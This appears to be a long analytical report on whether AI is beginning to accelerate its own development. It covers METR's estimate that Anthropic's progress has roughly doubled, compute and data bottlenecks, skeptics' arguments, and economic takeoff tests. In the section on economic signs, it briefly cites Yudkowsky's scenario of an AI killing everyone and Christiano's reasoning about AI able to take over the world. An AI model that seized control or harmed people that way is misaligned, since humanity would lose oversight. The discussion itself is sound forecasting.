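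Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. The 95 percent intervals were 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either condition could fail. The capability condition held in 85 percent of the simulations and the efficiency condition in 56 percent. Both held in 49 percent, the share that ended in an explosion.

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency is more likely to be the limit, since it had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

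Even the more reliable result depends on very mixed data. Three of the four efficiency estimates imply gains of 2.5 to 3.2 times a year. The fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, implies about 9 percent a year. Leaving out the fourth and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26. The estimate of how much of the remaining work each doubling of the horizon automates depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli included tasks of more than one hour, each doubling automated only about 30 percent.

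An efficiency return of 1.07 would also produce a very slow explosion. If researchers never duplicated one another's work, each doubling of efficiency would take about 4 percent less time than the last. Starting from today's pace of one doubling every nine months, the curve would take about 17 years to reach infinity. If the first doubling took one month, it would take less than two years. So the initial increase in research effort matters far more here than whether the return is just above or just below 1.

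Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers, not the computing power for training new systems or for experiments. It also assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count merely as more efficient at that task, although other forecasters consider superhuman research judgment one of the main ways an explosion could happen.

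### Can research outrun its experiments?

Millions of automated researchers would still have to test their ideas in experiments, which need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor can replace computing power. The standard measure of this is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is 0, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers.

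Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 with one method and −0.10, effectively zero, with the other. The methods differ in how they count computing power. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. But if its largest models have also grown tenfold, it can run only as many full-scale experiments as before. If progress depends on full-scale experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits it no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues accept that this would rule out a software explosion.

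Forethought lists several ways around the limit. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of any given size. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could plan experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running them and stop them once the result was clear. They could also focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and supporting software.

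These replies are plausible, but the historical record supports the skeptics on one point. Researchers may have found so many improvements because growing computing power kept letting them work at scales nobody had explored. The low fourth estimate in Tadepalli's calculation supports this explanation, because it is based on most of the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 coming from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, fewer such gains would become available. Tadepalli also cites a research growth rate that includes computing power for experiments. Using that rate, 1.15 instead of 0.86, would lower the efficiency return to 0.80.

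### Tasks that only people can do

Chan and colleagues describe theoretical work showing that an explosion is possible even while some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as automation of both hardware and software research advances quickly enough. Tadepalli's capability condition likewise requires the share of tasks left to humans to keep shrinking fast enough, but not to reach zero.

Nobody knows which tasks will be automated last, but Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that tasks requiring judgment are good candidates. If a few tasks can't be automated for years, the share of work done by humans will stop shrinking even though the time horizon keeps growing. Tadepalli's assumption that each doubling automates the same fraction of the remaining work would then be wrong.

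### Waiting for the next model

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every round of improvement requires a new training run of that length, training time limits how much research can speed up, just as delayed neutrons limited how fast the chain reaction grew in the Chicago pile.

But developers could shorten the runs. If researchers made a two-month training run 30 times more efficient, Forethought suggests using a factor of three to finish in about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better system. If each run is shorter than the last by the same percentage, even an endless series of runs would take a finite amount of time. Developers can also improve a finished model without starting over. Chan and colleagues consider both approaches real possibilities but say it is unclear how far either can go.

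Long training runs could make progress look more abrupt even as they slow it down. If research went ten times as fast while training still took three months, each new model could include two and a half years of progress at the old pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such large steps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harms caused by intermediate systems. This is the most likely way for the feedback loop to produce something close to a jump, at least for people outside the laboratory. Researchers inside it would see the improvements accumulate from one experiment to the next.

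### Learning what nobody has written down

AI systems also need data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues project that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this limit by letting models generate their own solutions and learn from the ones that pass a check. AI research suits this method fairly well, because a system can change some code, run it and measure the result.

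The method is harder to apply elsewhere. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, as saying there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire" to design tasks about security attacks. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that much of what experts know exists only in their heads, or depends on studies nobody has done yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

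Davidson, on the other hand, expects automated researchers to find a way for AI to learn from much less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little data is clearly possible. He argues that an AI that could pick up law, video games and drug discovery from digital practice would have a general method of learning, and might then need only a small amount of human data for physical work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts this and expects AI to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

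Reed's argument is weaker for AI research than for chipmaking, because AI companies can record nearly everything their own researchers do. That makes an uneven acceleration quite likely. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as improving AI systems, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy, and show that narrow abilities can accelerate without broad ones. The time horizon on software tasks could then rise rapidly while AI improved only slowly at running a factory or a hospital. Systems would become superhuman at AI research before they were general, unless they discovered how to learn everything else.

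## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development, at least at Anthropic. The company's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and its use of its own AI is probably the main reason. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data, but the public can't see most of what convinced them.

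### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees studied how Anthropic builds its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. thezvi writes that Anthropic also gave the team data on unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents.

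The main public result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On such an index, this means that measures of ability like the time horizon double 1.9 times as often.

METR also considered the secret evidence in reaching its overall judgment. Most of the team think that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

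METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest explanation, did not cause the change. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it. Rodriguez says in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that none of these explains why the faster pace has lasted.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 percent figure is right, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

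So far AI has mostly helped as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones work. Claude had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on its own.

METR also looked for obstacles that could stop such a loop, including shortages of data, computing power for experiments and new algorithmic ideas. It saw no sign that any of them would prevent further progress within twelve months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the obstacles changed several times as new information came in. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether, for instance, chips for experiments are about to run short.

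### How firm is the doubling?

Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic was catching up after a slow start, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up in AI research as a whole. It also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case comparing them understates Anthropic's progress.

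Epoch AI found that progress across the industry sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Anthropic plausibly took longer than its rivals to benefit from these models. If so, part of its later acceleration would be a delayed form of the same speedup.

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by a different argument. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. The AI-safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but readers who accept this reply would be giving up an objection they can check because of unpublished evidence that they can't.

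According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli independently checked the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by what he found.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

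Anthropic's earlier public estimate, in its August risk report, was more modest, putting the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version that METR read. That version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

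The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement error, but it matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. Anthropic planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic, in its latest stock-market filing, accepts that it has now crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

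AECI covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so METR is unsure how far the doubling extends to broader and vaguer work. The index may also miss real progress. For example, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. It seems fairly certain that AI progress at Anthropic has sped up, because even the lowest of METR's variants gave a factor above 1, but it is still unclear whether the factor is 1.4 or 2.

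### Eight times the code

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

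Counting only merged code avoids the common mistake of counting everything that passes a test. METR's *Notes* summarize a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. But some merged code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes did not save the company four years of labor.

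Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of an engineer's job. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, a project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, and the engineer finishes 1.8 times as many projects. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the number of projects finished. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it because its people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

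This calculation assumes that every project still needs the same mix of coding and other work, but in that case the amount of code would also have risen only 1.8-fold. It rose eightfold, so engineers must be using much more code for each result. They might, for example, build and test three versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to build. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from standard economic assumptions that eight times the code implies more than twice the output per researcher. If coding is half of the work, a common formula for how one kind of work replaces another gives an increase in output of the square root of eight, or 2.8 times. Others at METR disagree. A reader replied that extra code lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

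People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are even higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, employees using the best internal model put the gain at around 12 times in informal polls on the company's chat system, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. It had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

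There is good reason to distrust such answers. Between February and June 2025, METR measured the effect directly by comparing how long experienced open-source programmers took to complete tasks with and without AI. They took about 20 percent longer with AI. Anthropic cites METR's research as evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and it thinks the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold.

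METR cannot simply repeat the experiment with better models. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR calls the data from its follow-up study unreliable, mainly because developers now expect so much from AI. They tend to withhold the tasks on which it would help most, and the keenest users probably don't take part at all. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. METR therefore regards the measured effect as a likely lower bound. Self-reports probably overstate the effect, and no one has a trustworthy figure between the two.

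### How long can the models work alone?

In early September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its models complete research tasks with and without human help. Naam points out that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded unaided only 86 percent of the time. If a day's research consisted of 32 such tasks, and mistakes were independent and never repaired, a model would complete the day's work unaided less than 1 percent of the time. Naam argues that fully autonomous research requires long chains of reliable work.

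More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Rundown AI notes that the success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI describes its current system as a research "intern" that handles well-defined tasks under direction, and aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

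The two accounts differ on whether the models improved during the year. Help Net Security reports that success rates in several difficulty categories generally rose between January and July. Naam finds that in July, models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, close to the average length for the first seven months. Both can be true if most of the gains came on longer tasks, where success rates were still below 80 percent.

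OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. That could be a sign of faster research, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that available compute had also grown substantially. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

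Anthropic's figures show a similar division of labor. Naam describes a company graph in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of research work end to end, up from almost none earlier in the year. The two accounts are consistent because people were still supervising that quarter.

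The models do best when somebody has set the goal and the way to measure success. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original program is, and that real training runs won't speed up by this much.

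Choosing the next step is harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude was about to take a wrong turn, and asked various models to suggest a different step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The results show improvement, but because Anthropic selected the first set of moments for the researchers' poor choices, they don't show that Claude has better research judgment than the people it works with.

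Anthropic has also tried having Claude agents carry out a whole research project, on ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

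Models can still speed up research without working alone. METR's doubling comes mostly from people and models working together. A model that can't invent a training method may still save its user weeks in testing one. Favaro and Clark argue that this is enough for progress to compound, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They say people who spend nearly all their time choosing directions can steer far more work than before, even if Claude never learns to choose directions well.

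### The skeptics' case

Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects it eventually to do so without people, but he doubts this will cause an explosion. In September 2026, he calculated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is just to sustain itself. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, but he thinks runaway progress to general superintelligence would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

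Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith, lists Naam's main reasons. AI can automate only short stretches of research. Each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Faster progress therefore requires exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

The last of these has held up worst. Growth in both METR's time horizon and Epoch's index had already sped up around 2024, and METR's evidence from Anthropic, published two months after his essay, points to a further increase. The argument about short stretches of work is well supported, but it applies more to full automation than to the assisted research happening now.

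Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times is also much larger than the one implied by Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate a 9 percent gain in research productivity per index point, against the 15 percent needed, which is a shortfall of less than a factor of two. This disagreement suggests that nobody can yet measure the strength of the loop well. The size of the shortfall also affects how much warning we would have, since continued improvement could close a twofold gap much sooner than a tenfold one.

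The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they found, Smith reports, that each additional unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

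Nearly everyone in this debate, including people who predict an explosion, expects each doubling of software efficiency to take more work than the last. The rate of increase matters most. If AI research were fully automated and the stock of chips stayed fixed, an explosion could still happen if each doubling took 40 percent more work than the last, but not if it took 140 percent more. Past spending is an imperfect guide to this rate because it includes both the wages of people whom AI might replace and the cost of chips, which it cannot replace.

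The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite, in a case Smith also summarizes. He says AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has gone from hopeless to superhuman in a few years. Both reward persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighboring fields, and in both, computers can check the results and let models practice thousands of times. He adds that models already work about ten times as fast as people and can do so around the clock, so each automated researcher could do about 50 times as much in a week as a human.

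The comparison with mathematics is reasonable for tasks like making a program run faster, where Claude's improvement has been just as dramatic. It is weaker for new training methods, because checking a proof takes very little computation, whereas finding out whether a method works on the largest models requires training one. METR's finding, reported by EconoTimes, that AI had not yet done major model-training work on its own suggests that this kind of research had not yet had a breakthrough, but one could have said the same of mathematics in 2023.

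### From a doubling to a runaway

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capability grows through both training compute and better software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not account for the whole speed-up.

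Better software also depends on chips, which researchers need for their experiments. If labor and chips matter equally, a two- to threefold improvement requires labor to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required speedup keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that it is tenfold today, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one.

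That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. The polls were casual, and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If algorithms account for 80 percent of normal progress, software has to improve only 2.25 times as fast and labor has to increase about fivefold, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. If METR's true figure is 1.4 instead of 2, the required increases fall much further.

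Cotra's last step does bear on the loop. If AI had given researchers a single boost and then stopped getting better, progress would have jumped and then drifted back toward its old rate as ideas became harder to find. The standard research equation can show how fast, assuming that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5 and that software used to become 2.5 times as efficient every year. If a boost tripled the pace of software progress, the pace would fall to about 1.7 times the old one after a year and 1.4 times after two. Anthropic has kept up its faster pace for about a year, which suggests that AI's contribution has kept growing, provided that METR is right about the cause.

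In a runaway, the pace of progress keeps rising, so an AI contribution that grows just fast enough to sustain a doubled pace does not produce one. METR's published estimate describes only one change of slope. It also can't be used to infer r, the return that determines whether a fully automated loop accelerates, because people still direct the research and Anthropic's stock of chips is still growing.

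The time each loop takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Otherwise, growth may still be faster than exponential. Anthropic's three newest internal models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express. New models were arriving every month or two, but three dates are too few to show that the interval is shrinking.

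Rodriguez extrapolates that if the acceleration compounds, the time needed for two years of progress would fall from one year to six months, and then to three months. No one has yet published a measurement of the drop to six months. It would also be hard to detect quickly, because even after a full year of data, the interval around METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A further rise from 1.9 to 2.5 could therefore go unnoticed for months.

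## Would the economy show the turn first?

Research could speed up severalfold inside a few AI companies without visibly changing the world economy. Paul Christiano nevertheless expects the economy to change early. His essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), quoted by AI Impacts, turns that expectation into a definition of slow takeoff: world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

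"Slow" is relative here. World output would have to grow 19 percent a year to double in four years, whereas its last doubling before the pandemic took from 2000 to 2019. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise every accelerating economy would pass the test.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy. He reasons that if a developer can raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world, because its owner would earn enormous profits for those six months. He describes the opposing view as one in which growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent, without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

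In a line-by-line response, Yudkowsky rejects even that description (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, mainly because regulation and slow adoption limit economic growth more than technology does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour saves almost no time when approval takes months. Flawless translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. Countries could already grow much faster by opening their borders and building more houses, but their laws forbid it, and he expects those laws to stop AIs from building houses too. He thinks only an AI powerful enough to get around such obstacles would show up in the statistics, and by then it would be too late.

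Christiano answers that deployment will speed up gradually. Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so systems in between should take an intermediate time. That seems right for work such as programming, where a company can adopt a new tool without asking a regulator. Yudkowsky's examples are still a good reason not to rely on world output for warning, because AI research, the work that matters most for a takeoff, is a tiny part of the economy.

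The definition can also give odd results. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that can fully replace people, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output grows by 3 percent a year. If AI output triples every year, world output more than doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, world output rises by only about a quarter in the corresponding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output follows a plain exponential with no turn in both cases.

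### Three growth modes and perhaps a fourth

Growth has sped up by enormous factors before. Robin Hanson divides economic history into modes, each with a roughly constant doubling time, and gives these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008):

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
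| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

Hanson writes that if a fourth mode brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double in a week to a month. His own figures give longer doubling times, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

The shorter range is closer to the results in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fitted two kinds of curve to estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson prefers the curve that treats the industrial transition as unfinished, with an eventual doubling time of 6.3 years. It puts the next mode's doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The other curve fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but its estimates of the next doubling time range from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the abstract of a later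 version, Hanson says that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century.

The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. The hunting economy doubled about nine times before the next mode took over, and the farming economy seven times. The industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, which would make a new mode overdue. Hanson also considers animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. Comparing industry with that era gives a date of about 2075.

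He suggests the cause would be machines that can do most mental work. Improving any one industry would not be enough, because each is a small part of the economy, whereas about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. People take decades to raise and educate, while a factory could produce machine workers as fast as customers wanted them. The machines would not have to keep getting smarter, so economic growth could speed up sharply even if the feedback loop in AI research died out.

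Hanson expects that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the speed of growth, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. That could count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. If the economy grew by 5, 5, 15 and 45 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling, its total growth over those years would be 84 percent, short of the doubling the test requires.

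### Infinity in 2047

Hanson's modes are exponentials that meet at corners, so each transition is a real knee. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI-safety work, David Roodman instead fitted world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with a single accelerating curve that allows for random shocks. The curve is hyperbolic and most likely reaches infinity around 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side.

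The acceleration comes from reinvesting output in technology as well as in people, skills and machines. Roodman's example starts with one unit of each and one unit of output a year. Doubling the people, skills and machines doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to reinvest, each input then grows by four units instead of one. This triples each input, from two to six, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth does not accelerate this way in the standard models of the 1950s because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, however rich society becomes.

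Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point, because something it leaves out begins to matter. New ideas take time to spread, for instance, and growth uses up natural resources. When he added resources to a version of the model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He still concludes that the human economy is unstable over the long run and that another explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI.

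The curve also fits the last two centuries badly. Roodman used it to predict output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, fitting it each time only to the data before that date. Actual output was above the 90th percentile of the predictions all three times, which favors Hanson's idea of a separate industrial mode. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the curve predicts. World output would have had to grow about 11 percent a year from 2019 to reach the $500 trillion the curve gives for 2037, and actual growth has been far slower.

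Earlier hyperbolic projections also failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues projected, apparently in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, its growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The best-fitting hyperbola in Hanson's 1998 paper projected that world output would become infinite in 2004.

One reason for the slowdown may be that people in rich countries have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to as many extra people who can have ideas. AI could restore that link, because a company can use its revenue to buy more computing power. If it does, the long-run record is a better guide to the future than the last fifty years, but we can't tell from that record whether it will.

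### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a change had begun. In his model, whether growth keeps rising depends on how easily information can replace labor, materials and other inputs. If it replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), production shifts toward the fastest-improving part of the economy, and growth keeps rising. If it does not, even huge improvements in computers eventually make no difference to growth, because people with iPhones still "cannot eat the electronic output", as Nordhaus writes.

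*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. In that simulation, capital improves by a steady 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. So a knee in the economy would not prove there had been a knee in technology.

Nordhaus first tested consumer demand, using American spending on 89 categories of goods and services since 1929. For demand to raise growth, people would have to spend a rising share of their money on whatever gets cheaper fastest. They generally did the opposite. He then checked six signs on the production side:

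| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fail |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share was rising by about half a percentage point a year | Pass |
| Capital goods become rapidly cheaper | Apart from computers, prices fell slowly | Fail |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly | Fail |
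| Information makes up a rising share of capital | It did, slowly | Pass |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fail |

At the rates Nordhaus measured, even the two signs that passed would take about a century to reach the levels a singularity implies. He published the final version of his paper in 2021, before ChatGPT, so we can learn little about language models from his tests. They also measure an economy in which computers help people. If AI became able to replace workers outright, the elasticity could change, and estimates from past data would not show that in advance.

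The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows his six indicators over time, with set rules for how strongly each one points to a takeoff. During a transition, the lab would expect interest rates and growth to rise greatly, along with the share of costs that goes to capital, especially software and computers. It cautions that even if every indicator pointed to a takeoff, this would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

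### Able to do the work, and doing it

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economy will change slowly even if AI improves quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting them, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people and organizations change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had rebuilt their factories around it, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

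Hanson's 2008 essay offers a reply to the comparison with electricity. Once somebody has trained one machine mind for a job, he argued, training the next costs no more than a software update, and slow committees will lose ground to organizations run by fast machines. Unlike an electric motor, which could not help redesign the factory around it, a sufficiently general AI could also do much of the work of fitting itself into a company. This is a good reason to expect adoption to speed up as systems become more capable, but law, liability and customers who want a human doctor would still cause delays. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals and weakest for AI laboratories, which can use a new model on the day they finish training it.

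### What flat figures can rule out

American productivity has grown only slightly faster lately. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, estimates that output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent in 2025, just under the long-run average of 2 percent. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from a fund manager, gives 2.9 percent for the year to the first quarter of 2026, a rate at which output per hour would double in 24 years.

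Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients AI was making a large contribution, citing rising output and falling employment in information and communication technology. GSFM instead suspects an effect of building data centers, which adds to output but needs few workers, so output per hour rises even if nobody works any better. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025.

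CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent productivity growth with earlier booms. In the 1995–2000 boom, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. After the 2009 crisis, productivity rose mainly because employers cut labor faster than output fell. CSIS finds that the recent growth looks more like the post-2009 rise.

Investors are betting on a much larger effect. The five biggest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend roughly twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. The spending is evidence of what the companies expect, but they could be wrong.

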